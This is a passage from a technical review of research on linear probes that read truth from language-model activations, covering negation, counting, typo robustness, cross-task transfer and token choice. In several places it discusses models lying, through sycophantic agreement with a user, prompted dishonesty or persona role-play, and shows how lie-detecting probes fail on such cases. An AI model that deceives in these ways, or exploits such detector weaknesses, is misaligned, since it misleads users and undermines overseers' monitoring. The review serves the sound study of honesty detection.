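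Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation by training probes on 10,000 nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes were accurate on translations but did worse than chance on some datasets where plausible sentences tend to be false. High accuracy on translations alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned truth. The number result is persuasive because plausibility and truth are almost unrelated in the number sentences, so learning plausibility would barely have helped a probe trained on them.

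Their plots also gave an early sign that the layer matters. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, one axis separated true from false city sentences, and another separated true from false negations of those sentences. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then became perpendicular, and lined up in later layers.

### Two directions instead of one

*Truth is Universal* traces the negation failure to the polarity-sensitive direction. In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, the researchers used least squares to estimate this direction and the general truth direction from affirmative and negated sentences on five topics, then tested both on a sixth. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 for both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative sentences but close to 0 for negated ones.

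They then checked whether two directions were enough. For each topic and sentence form, they averaged the activations of the true sentences and of the false ones, which removes most variation unrelated to truth and leaves one true-false axis per dataset. Among the six axes for affirmative sentences, the strongest component explained about 60% of the variance, compared with the 17% (one sixth) expected if the axes were unrelated and equally long. Negated sentences bring the number of axes to twelve, and the two strongest components explained more than 60% of the variance, again compared with 17%. These two components nearly coincided with the general and polarity-sensitive directions, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.97.

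Adding German sentences, or claims joined by "and" or "or", produced no large third component. But up to 40% of the truth-related variance lay outside the two directions, and *Truth is Universal* claims only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

For familiar sentence forms, balanced training data was enough to repair the probes without separating the two directions. On unseen topics, the method built on the general direction reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary logistic regression on the same balanced data and 92.2% for the mean difference. Separating the directions helped more with new forms. The method beat logistic regression on claims joined by "and" or "or", and it scored 94% against 79% on 104 clearly truthful or clearly false replies in role-play scenarios.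 However, the mean difference, which does not separate the directions, reached 90% on those replies. Role-play remains a weak point for probes more generally. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many of eight earlier probes fail when a model adopts a persona whose beliefs contradict reality.

### The same test at every layer

Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of their four models, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters, on nine tasks that require increasingly many steps:

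| Task | Form of the sentence |
|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| Negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| Two facts | "It is the case both that [fact] and [fact]." |
| Counting, two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
| Counting, five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: [five cities]." |
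| Double counting, six cities | The same with two countries, each with its own count |
| One operation | "37 + 15 = 52." |
| Two operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." |
| Three operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model tested, a probe trained on single facts was nearly perfect on held-out sentences of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. That score is not enough to choose a layer, because in layers 4 to 10 the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 on negated facts. It ranked almost every false negated sentence above every true one. In the middle layers it ranked them correctly.

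The polarity-sensitive direction initially explains more of the truth-related variance than the general direction, but this changes over the same range of layers. Each explains about a third at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction explains more while the polarity-sensitive direction's share is falling. *Truth is Universal* analysed layer 12 in a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing rather than a lasting property of how it represents truth.

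This result changes the earlier finding but doesn't refute it, because the general direction still exists and becomes easier to find. It also suggests a problem with how researchers pick layers. *Truth is Universal* chose the layer where true and false activations are furthest apart relative to their spread, and that layer turned out to be in transition. When Poulis and colleagues computed the same ratio for their nine tasks, it peaked at different layers for different tasks.

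Some older results do not fit this pattern. Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, and their probes still gave many negated facts the wrong label. Their model was older, their probes were nonlinear, and they read the last word instead of the full stop. Any of these differences could explain the result, and no experiment has varied them one at a time on the same sentences. For now, the claim that the polarity problem disappears by the middle layers is well supported for city sentences in recent small models.

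### Counting and arithmetic

Task difficulty limits the probes more than negation does. The probes reached almost perfect scores by the early to middle layers on single facts, negated facts, pairs of facts and two-city counts. Truth became readable much later in the model for arithmetic and the longer counting tasks, which makes sense if the model must compute a result before its activations can reflect whether the stated one is right.

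The two-city count behaves like a pair of facts because the model can solve it without counting: to check that exactly two of two cities are in France, it only has to confirm both. This shortcut doesn't work with three cities, and the score of a probe trained and tested on the same task fell from nearly 1.0 to roughly 0.8. Going from three cities to five made little further difference, so the drop seems to come from the need to count more than from the exact length of the list.

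Transfer fell further. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city counts had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city counts, while a probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues point out that the model must have some information about whether the longer counts are right, since a linear probe can find it. That information lies along a different direction from the one that works for two cities. They do not report how well a classifier could do from simple features of the text, so those features may account for some of the 0.82.

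Arithmetic gave a similar result. A probe trained on one-operation equations was accurate on new ones, much less accurate on equations with two operations, and worse still on those with three. Training on two operations still left the AUROC on three below 0.65. But the one-operation probe reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the single-fact, negated-fact and two-fact tasks. It therefore worked better on sentences about cities than on longer equations, the opposite of what we would expect if it had only learned features of arithmetic.

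Poulis and colleagues acknowledge several confounds. Harder sentences tend to be longer, the truth signal may be nonlinear or spread over several tokens, and the probe may have learned features specific to each task. Length probably doesn't explain the counting result, because probes trained on single facts transfer well to the 21-word example of two joined facts but badly to the 14-word five-city example. For arithmetic, length and difficulty do rise together, so the data can't separate their effects.

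A bigger gap is that the researchers did not check whether the models could do the tasks. The false equations are off by at most 10, so spotting the error takes an exact calculation. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't carry out three operations while reading a sentence, there is no truth value for a probe to find, and the poor score reflects the model's arithmetic. Comparing the probe with the model's own answers to the same equations would settle this. The limit on counting appeared in all four models and remained when the researchers added an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct.

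### Typos, word order and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made mostly superficial changes that, unlike negation and counting, should not alter what a sentence claims. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They also included negation. They tested ten models on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences and on questions from three benchmarks, with each question joined to a candidate answer.

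Their design differs from the others in an important way. They trained and tested each probe on sentences with the same alteration, so the probe never had to transfer from clean text to altered text. This measures whether any direction separates true from false in the altered sentences. Combining it with a transfer test distinguishes cases that either one alone would confuse:

| Probe trained on original sentences, tested on altered ones | Probe trained and tested on altered sentences | Likely explanation |
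|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | One direction works for both |
| Fails | Succeeds | Truth is still readable, but not along the learned direction |
| Fails | Fails | No readable truth signal at that token and layer |

Adding "not" to sentences had no effect on the AUROC of retrained probes. Haller and colleagues concluded that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the trained probe, not the model's representation.

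The other alterations did lower the scores. Haller and colleagues compared them by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the tokens in a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, all their methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original true-false sentences, and scores fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order raised the perplexity. Translation lowered scores more sharply even though it barely changed the perplexity. The decline was slightly steeper for benchmark questions that the model answered correctly in their original form than for the full set, so a lack of factual knowledge doesn't explain it.

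They conclude that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to the training data, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. Some alterations probably change whether a sentence is true. For example, one wrong letter can make "Indium has the symbol In" false. No one reports checking the machine translations. A native speaker did check the German sentences in *Truth is Universal*, and a probe trained only on English scored just a few percentage points lower on German. That study's simpler sentences may also have helped.

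Another weakness is that Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for the original sentences and used the same layer for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to process a misspelled sentence, the signal may have been present in a later layer. This seems a real possibility, since Poulis and colleagues found that harder tasks become readable in later layers.

Not every model degraded. For Gemma-3-4B, the slope of AUROC against perplexity was indistinguishable from zero on all four datasets. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, had the steepest slopes, but that comparison is doubtful. Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardized, yet a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1, and theirs reach −5.3. If the slopes still depend on the units of perplexity, a better language model could look more brittle only because its perplexities span a narrower range,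 so that the same fall in AUROC produces a steeper slope.

### Does a more capable model have a more consistent direction?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the negation failures to the model. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about one topic and tested them on the negations of the same sentences, so both sets involved the same facts. They did this for six topics in eight Llama models, using three kinds of linear probe and one kind of nonlinear probe.

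| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated sentences |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues infer that simple probes are good enough, and that where they fail, the model itself represents truth inconsistently across affirmative and negated sentences.

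This result is compatible with that of Haller and colleagues, who blamed the probe, although the two seem to conflict. A model can separate true from false along a different direction in each kind of sentence, so that a retrained probe succeeds where a transferred one fails. We would call that failure a fault in the probe only if a shared direction exists that better training data would have revealed. Llama-3.1-8B has at least a weak shared direction even at layer 7.

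The trend with capability is plausible and agrees with Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so "6 of 6" could include directions that barely beat chance. They also tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced. The smaller model might have transferred on more topics a few layers later. The trend may therefore arise partly because stronger models reach a polarity-independent representation earlier relative to the chosen layer, rather than because weaker models never reach one. Running the test at every layer would distinguish these explanations, but it would not separate capability from size or training data, which also differ between these models.

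Bao and colleagues also trained probes on all the affirmative and negated sentences and tested them on compound claims in Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe beat chance on claims with "and" and claims with "or", though the results for "or" were weaker on three topics. As a control, they replaced the model's weights with random numbers. Probes trained and tested on animal sentences then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. At least for these sentences, a probe can't find a truth direction from the words alone, so the information must have come from the model's training.

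### What an edit leaves unchanged

One clear failure shows that a direction is not universal, but the cause is harder to find because even a small edit changes several things at once. Adding "not" reverses the truth value, makes the sentence longer and changes how plausible it is. Controls are therefore important. The two-city lists, for example, have the same format as the longer lists but require no counting.

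A probe's success on edited sentences rules out only the features whose link to truth the edit breaks. Transfer to negated sentences is evidence that the probe isn't tracking plausibility or the close association between a city and its country, because both usually go with falsehood once "not" is present. It doesn't rule out a property that still goes with truth after the edit. Levinstein and Herrmann list several that would fit their data, including "true and easy to verify online", "true and in the style of Wikipedia" and "true and commonly believed". They argue that researchers can never exclude all of these, because researchers can label only sentences whose truth they are sure of, while a probe is meant to judge sentences whose truth they don't know. Wrong labels make the problem worse, because a probe for textbook knowledge will outscore a probe for truth if the dataset labels false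 textbook claims as true. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely taught but arguably false.

The right sentences could still reveal that some probes detect something other than truth. For example, a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" should give a low score to a true claim that few people believe, and also to the claim's negation, because it is false. A probe for truth should score one of the two high. Datasets that contain only uncontroversial facts have no such pairs, however researchers edit the sentences.

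## Transfer between tasks and training on many tasks

Changing the whole task is a harder test for a probe than negating a sentence or lengthening a list, because those changes still leave sentences that resemble its training set. A probe trained on common misconceptions might be tested on news summaries, arithmetic solutions or claims about a novel. If a model represents truth along one direction, the probe should still rank true items above false ones. Some researchers find that probes do this after enough varied training, while others find nearly unrelated directions for different tasks.

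### From one dataset to forty-one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, began with a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, as several earlier probes had been. In LLaMA2-7b-chat, the probe classified 82.3% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, while the model itself reached 63.0% when asked whether each answer was correct. On eight datasets from other tasks, the probe's average accuracy fell to 54.4%, well below that of the model's own judgments.

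They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They trained new probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and kept three tasks for testing: short factual questions, summarization and sentence completion. The eight test datasets were the same as before, so the accuracies are comparable:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
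| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus the other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including examples from the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

In Mistral-7b, the mean-difference probe reached 77.1% accuracy on the unseen tasks, while the model averaged 64.8% when asked directly. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if each dataset has its own confounds, which partly cancel out when datasets are combined and leave a shared signal.

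The result is good evidence for something shared, but not necessarily for a truth direction in the sense used so far. The probe's input was the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers, joined into one vector. Probes on the residual stream were at least 3 points less accurate. The accuracies also depend on a fixed threshold of zero, so the TruthfulQA probe may have failed partly because of its threshold.

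The source of the false examples is a more serious problem. For multiple-choice questions, Liu and colleagues picked a wrong option at random. For many other datasets, they had GPT-4 write a convincing false answer to pair with the original true one. If GPT-4's answers have a recognizable style, a probe could transfer between datasets by detecting it. Training on the test datasets raised the logistic regression probe's accuracy on two collections of news summaries from 64% and 81% to 90% and 96%, so the false summaries probably differ from the true ones in some easily learned way. Nobody has checked whether the transferred probe uses that difference.

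*Rift* (2026) contains an extreme example of this problem. In a small Qwen model, probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) separated lies from honest answers in the other two, with an AUROC of 1.000 for all six pairs of training and test subjects. But every lie followed a prompt proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognize the prompt.

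### Probes of a model's own answers

The strongest evidence against a shared direction comes from probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* ran four models on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. For each test dataset, it trained a probe on each of the other datasets, using the token and layer that worked best for the test dataset, and measured how well the probe transferred.

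Transferred probes rarely beat a baseline that needs no activations from inside the model, although most scored above 0.5, which at first looked like evidence of a shared direction. The baseline takes the lowest logit among the tokens of the answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did beat the baseline. In Mistral-7b-instruct, their AUROC was 0.85 against the baseline's 0.75 for trivia, and 0.92 against 0.71 for mathematics.

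Transfer worked better between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts about films and answering trivia questions. The researchers concluded that models have several "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness. Probes transferred better from trivia to mathematics than from mathematics to trivia, which didn't fit this account.

Their scoring can both overstate and understate transfer. They counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, so a probe that ranked most answers backwards could appear successful. The comparison with logits could also hide a real shared direction. A transferred probe that only matches the logit baseline might still read a general representation of confidence, or it might make different mistakes and add useful information. We would have to combine the two scores to find out.

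Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked at the probe directions themselves. They collected answers from three models with up to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets: three of general factual questions, two of arithmetic problems, one of reading comprehension and one of biology questions. They used another language model to judge whether each answer was correct. Their main probes used activations from the last layer at the token that ends the answer.

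Probes trained on one factual dataset transferred to the others, but there was little transfer to or from biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the pair trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which are similar question sets, exceeded 0.7. Across all pairs, higher cosine similarity went with better transfer, with a correlation of 0.59.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which have a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. These were about as accurate as ordinary probes, and probes for different tasks used mostly different dimensions, usually with an overlap below 15%. They then tried three ways of recovering the direction for one task from the other six:

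- They trained one linear probe on all six datasets together.
- They took the six separate probe directions $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_6$ and looked for the best combination $\theta_\alpha = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i$. They chose the weights $\alpha_i$ using labelled examples from the target task.
- They trained a nonlinear classifier that could send different activations to different small networks.

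None did as well as a probe trained on the target task. The second attempt is the most informative because it used the correct answers and still did worse. Part of the target direction therefore lies outside the space spanned by the other six directions.

However, a transferred probe can do worse than a task-specific probe and still have something in common with it. If each task has a shared part and a specific part, the target's own probe can use both, so it will always have an advantage. The size of that advantage, which Azizian and colleagues emphasize, indicates how much is specific. Liu and colleagues emphasize the transferred probe's margin over 0.5, which indicates how much is shared.

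### Near-perpendicular directions

A cosine slightly below 0.5 would still be strong evidence that two directions are related, because random directions in activations with this many dimensions usually have cosines close to zero. Other studies have found much lower cosines.

Armstrong and colleagues computed a direction for each of three multiple-choice benchmarks by taking the average difference between correct and wrong answers. The benchmarks were the science questions of ARC-Challenge, high-school biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA. In three of their five models, no two directions had an absolute cosine above 0.16, and in Llama-3.1-8B the largest was 0.10. Some pairs were more similar in the other two models, with a cosine of 0.30 between the science and TruthfulQA directions in Gemma-2-2B and 0.31 between the science and biology directions in Qwen-2.5-7B.

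They next used the science direction to choose answers on other benchmarks. The table compares its accuracy with that of choosing the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, in percentage points:

| Test set | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
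| HellaSwag (plausible sentence endings) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The TruthfulQA rows support the case for separate directions. HellaSwag is less informative, because in two of the three models even its own direction did worse than the baseline. The biology row shows that a low cosine is weak evidence for separate directions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions were nearly perpendicular, yet the science direction raised biology accuracy by 20.4 points, while the direction from biology's own examples didn't raise it at all. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small MMLU validation sets, which contain only 10 to 30 questions per subject. A poorly estimated direction has a low cosine with almost every direction, including the one it was meant to estimate.

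To interpret a low cosine, we need to know how similar two directions from the same task would be. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, divided TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and computed a mean-difference direction from each. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.85 across three models. Directions from TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues had an average cosine of only 0.12 with one another, so poor estimation can't explain the gap.

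Lee and colleagues conclude that different types of hallucination correspond to different directions, and that dataset quirks are not the main reason for the low cosines. The first claim may be right, but their comparison doesn't establish the second. The two halves of TruthfulQA share a format, source and labelling rules, so dataset quirks would also produce a high cosine within TruthfulQA and a low one between datasets. A better test would compare the same kind of error in two formats, or different kinds of error in the same format.

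Their data also cast doubt on the evidence from sparse probes. When they trained such probes on different, heavily overlapping portions of the same dataset, only 4 of the 20 most important dimensions appeared every time. Many dimensions carry similar information, so two sparse probes can use different ones even when the underlying signal is the same. Azizian and colleagues find more overlap between tasks that transfer well, so overlap is somewhat informative, but a figure of 15% is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between probes trained on the same task.

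*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that two probes with a cosine of about 0.1 still transferred, with an AUROC of 0.83, when the researchers restricted them to a smaller shared subspace. The paper attributes the low cosine to features that each probe learned from its own task, and argues that mean-difference directions avoid these features. This can't explain low cosines in general, because Armstrong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both found them using mean differences. Individual neurons also carry domain-specific signals. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that classifiers built on such neurons did worse outside their training domain in every model it tested.

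### Directions of different generality

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides can be right. On their account, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in several domains, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of these. It may fail in other domains because the domain-specific directions dominate the mixture, even though a general direction exists.

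They built datasets for five types of truth:

| Type | Example of a true or acceptable item |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides." |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level." |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C." |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor." |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information." |

A language model wrote the true claims for the first four types, then made false versions by methods such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong name. The researchers removed ambiguous items by hand and kept about 1,200 claims per type. They adapted 4,000 ethical examples from an existing dataset. For most types, they presented each claim to the model as its own reply to "Please tell me a fact."

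The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Ying and colleagues averaged the activations over the reply instead of reading only the last token. They trained one logistic regression probe per domain and tested each on every other domain. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes also transferred well among the five types. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical claims.

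They chose layer 33 because it gave the best average transfer among these same five types, so the scores are probably a little too high. Even so, such scores would be unlikely if every subject had its own unrelated direction. A probe that works on both physics and *The Lord of the Rings* can't be tracking only whether a statement describes the real world.

Transfer failed when the model lied by agreeing with a user's wrong answer or by following a prompt to act dishonestly. The average AUROC in these cases was about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all the domains together, including three existing honesty benchmarks, worked well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists but that training on one domain doesn't find it.

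### Isolating the directions by erasure

To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues used two procedures that remove information from activations. They call the first Stratified INLP, after an existing method called iterative nullspace projection. It works as follows:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its direction $w$ to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation by replacing $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
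3. Train a new probe on what remains. Its direction is perpendicular to the first. Repeat this several times to collect the most general directions.
4. Do the same with groups of related domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional claims, to collect and remove directions that only those domains share.
5. Train separate probes on what is left, one domain at a time, and test each on the other domains.

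The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on an insider-trading benchmark, and the next few directions also worked in every domain. Most directions from the final step were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. The paper is inconsistent about how many shared directions it removed before that step, with counts that add up to 14 in the main text and 22 in the appendix.

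The second procedure looks for directions between these extremes. It uses LEACE, a method that makes the smallest change to the activations that will prevent any linear probe from predicting a given label:

1. Choose one type of truth, such as logical, and use its labelled examples to work out the change.
2. Apply the same change to the activations from every domain.
3. Train a new probe on each domain and test it on all the others.

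After the erasure, probes for the remaining domains were still essentially perfect on their own domain, but each worked on only some of the others. Which ones failed depended on both the erased domain and the training domain. Ying and colleagues then fitted a simple model that divides the truth signal among all possible groups of domains. It assigned most of the signal to groups of three to six domains, rather than to a single direction for all domains or a separate direction for each.

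Both procedures find directions with the expected patterns, but such directions would exist in almost any case. Let $d_i$ be the mean difference between true and false activations in domain $i$. A direction $w$ ranks the average true item above the average false one when $w \cdot d_i$ is positive, and fails to distinguish them when it is zero. If the vectors $d_1, \ldots, d_{10}$ are linearly independent, we can choose any ten numbers $c_i$ and find a $w$ that satisfies

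$$w \cdot d_i = c_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so ten vectors, each the average difference between true and false statements in one domain, are almost certain to be linearly independent. If they are, one direction separates the average true and false scores in all ten domains, another does so only in the third, and others do so for every other combination of domains. Independence guarantees only that the averages differ. High accuracy also requires a small spread of scores, so the evidence is the accuracy of these directions rather than their existence.

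The number of directions found also depends partly on the method. In the earlier example with the nuisance feature, the best detector lies along (5, −4). If we remove this direction as in step 2, the remaining direction, (4, 5), still has an AUROC of 0.62. We have then found two perpendicular "truth directions", although the example has only one truth feature. Removing the mean difference instead leaves nothing for a linear probe to use. When Lee and colleagues did this with real activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499.

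The patchy transfer after LEACE is more persuasive. LEACE guarantees that accuracy on the erased type will drop to chance, but not that a probe trained on a second type will stop working on a third. If that probe does stop working, the original transfer between the second and third types must have relied at least partly on information they shared with the erased type.

### A general feature or a sum of specific ones?

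Ying and colleagues are right that a general truth direction could exist even if probes fail to transfer between pairs of tasks. But a probe trained on every domain may succeed by adding up domain-specific truth features, so its success doesn't prove that the model has a general one.

A small example shows why. Suppose ten domains each have a true-false gap of length 8, with noise of variance 1 in every direction. In one imaginary model, the ten gaps are all perpendicular, so the domains have nothing in common. In another, each gap contains the same shared part of length 2, and the rest is perpendicular. We train a mean-difference probe on one domain, then add up the directions from nine domains:

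| AUROC | Nothing shared | Small shared part |
|---|---|---|
| One-domain probe on another domain | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Nine-domain probe on the same nine domains | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Nine-domain probe on the tenth domain | 0.50 | 0.81 |

In the second model, the cosine between two domains is only 0.06 and transfer between pairs is weak. Training on nine domains still finds a useful shared direction, as Ying and colleagues suggest. However, the middle row is nearly the same for both models, so a probe's success on all of its training domains isn't evidence that they share anything. Finding out requires testing the probe on a domain left out of training.

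Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on held-out examples from domains it had already trained on, without leaving out a whole domain. One of their datasets also gives a specific reason to suspect that the probe is a sum of more specific directions. In the dataset with a prompt to act dishonestly, true statements count as lies because they go against the prompt. A probe that works both there and on ordinary facts has to give true statements high scores in one setting and low scores in the other, so it can't be detecting factual truth alone. It might be detecting whether a reply does what the user expects, or combining several signals. They suggest themselves that general directions could be sums of specific ones.

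Azizian and colleagues provide some evidence that a probe trained on many tasks is a sum of task-specific directions. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven task-specific probes, and both came close to each task-specific probe on its own task. This doesn't show that the seven directions are nearly perpendicular. They argue that overlapping probes would have interfered with one another, but adding seven identical probes would give the same direction and work just as well. Their other results do support their conclusion. Leaving the target task out of training reduced performance substantially, so much of the combined probe's success on each task must have come from that task's own examples.

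The best evidence on the other side comes from the unseen tasks of Liu and colleagues. A simple sum of unrelated directions should do no better than guessing on these tasks, but their probes did about 20 points better. Adding examples from the test datasets to the training data improved the logistic regression probe by another 10 points. If we set aside possible traces of GPT-4's style, the probes seem to pick up a shared signal and a substantial dataset-specific one.

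### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies differ partly in who wrote the answers. Liu and colleagues used prepared answers, and most of the items in Ying and colleagues' five types are prepared claims. Azizian and colleagues and *LLMs Know More Than They Show* had the model write its own answers.

Whether a falsehood was prepared or is the model's own mistake could matter a great deal. Ravfogel and colleagues found that in tiny models, a truth signal arises when the model compares the text with the answer it has memorized. A prepared falsehood usually differs from that answer, but a confident mistake may match it, in which case the comparison would detect nothing. Any signal would then have to come from something else, such as uncertainty.

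In a small experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues took a direction from prepared TruthfulQA answers and applied it to 817 of the model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions. The AUROC was 0.477, compared with 0.943 for a probe trained and tested on prepared answers. That direction had a cosine similarity of −0.095 with the direction for the model's own answers. Both sets of questions came from the same benchmark, so a change of subject can't explain the failure.

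Armstrong and colleagues had a similar result. They generated five answers to each TriviaQA question and used their science direction to pick one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% of the model's default answer. Always picking the best answer would have given 46.7%. They blame the format, because the direction came from short answers and the generated ones were often full sentences. But the experiment also changed the benchmark and the author of the answers, so it can't show which change was responsible.

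Bao and colleagues, however, report that probes trained on simple statements generalized to multiple-choice questions and to TriviaQA answers that Llama-3.1-8B had generated itself. Some of the apparent disagreement with *LLMs Know More Than They Show* may come from different standards of success. Bao and colleagues count scores above chance as generalization in much of their work, whereas *LLMs Know More Than They Show* also reports such scores but compares them with what the model's logits can achieve.

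The number of datasets also matters, though probably less. In the imaginary model with a small shared part, training on six domains gives an AUROC of 0.78 on a new domain, and training on 41 gives 0.89. Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and Liu and colleagues on 41, so we would expect Liu and colleagues to find a shared direction more easily even if both groups had studied the same model and the same kind of answers.

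Finally, the studies probed different layers. Azizian and colleagues used the last layer and one three-quarters of the way through the model, while Ying and colleagues used a middle layer they had selected for good transfer. The choice of layer can determine whether a probe transfers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe on plain statements and tested it on similar statements in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, it was 0.99 at layer 24. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable at later layers for reasoning than for simple facts, so a layer that suits one task may be too early for another. A transfer matrix from one layer can therefore make two tasks look unrelated when the model has finished processing only one of them by that layer.

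## Tests that change which token is read

Most of the probes described so far read the last token of a short sentence. In the simple model from earlier, each token carries a shared truth signal plus a part specific to that token. If that is right, a probe trained at one token should lose accuracy at others. Several groups have changed which token they use, but usually to build a better detector or steering method rather than to test this prediction, so their experiments tend to change other things too.

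### Why Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop

Marks and Tegmark picked their token by experiment. They gave Llama-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and was otherwise identical. They then used a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the activation for every token at every layer.
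2. Run the model on the Chicago prompt, but replace the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one. Let the model compute everything that follows from the replacement.
3. Record $\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$ for the next token.
4. Repeat for every combination of token and layer.

A swap that raises this difference shows that the activation contains something the model uses for its verdict. Three groups of activations had this effect:

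- **At the city's name.** These activations probably represent the city itself. They can't contain the statement's truth value, because the country comes later.
- **At the statement's last word and full stop.** Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that these store the truth value of the finished statement.
- **At the end of the prompt.** These contain the verdict. When Marks and Tegmark converted them directly into next-token probabilities, the top tokens were variants of "true".

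In the first version of the paper, the middle group spanned layers 8 to 14 of this model. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes at the full stop in layer 14 because they thought it probably held the richest representation of truth.

This result is a good reason to look for a truth direction at the full stop, but it doesn't show that a direction learned there works at other tokens. A swap copies everything that differs between the two runs, including which city the statement is about, so the full stop might hold information the model uses to reach the verdict rather than the verdict itself. The prompts also asked for a verdict, whereas the probes were trained on sentences that stood alone.

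The tokens that affect the model's answer also vary with the type of sentence. In Llama-2-70B, patching the full stop affected the answer for city sentences but not for Spanish-English translations. Probes trained on number comparisons still worked on translations in that model. So truth may be readable at a token even when the model doesn't rely on that token for its answer, and patching can't detect such a signal.

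### The words that carry the answer

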